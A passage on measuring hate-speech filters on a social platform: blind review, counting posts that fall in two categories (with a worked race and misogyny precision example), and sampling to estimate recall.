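Reviewers shouldn't know which filter flagged a post, or whether any filter did. A reviewer who knows that a filter flagged a post for misogyny may look harder for misogyny. The platform can avoid this by mixing flagged posts from every filter with unflagged ones and asking reviewers to mark each category that applies. Reviewers should also see the surrounding conversation. The same reviewers should work on all the categories, because otherwise a gap in measured precision between two filters might only reflect a difference between two teams of reviewers.

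The platform also needs a rule for posts that belong to two categories. Suppose reviewers check 680 posts flagged by a race filter and find that 612 are racist, a precision of 90%. Of those 612, 60 attack Black women and are also misogynistic. If the platform applies the EU's counting rule and files those 60 only under women, the race filter's precision falls to 81%, even though the filter hasn't changed. That nine-point drop is larger than the five-point gap the sample was designed to detect. The platform can avoid this by counting a flag as correct whenever any of the post's categories matches the filter. Publishing the full table of filters against categories would let others check the effect of the rule.

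Measuring recall takes much more work because it requires finding the posts that the filters missed. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in the random samples of tweets described earlier, reviewers would have to read about 97,000 random posts to find 680 hateful ones, and only some of those would be misogynistic. A platform can reduce the work by checking more of the posts that its filters scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to represent all posts. It still has to check some posts with very low scores, because a filter that can't detect a particular kind of misogyny will give those posts low scores.
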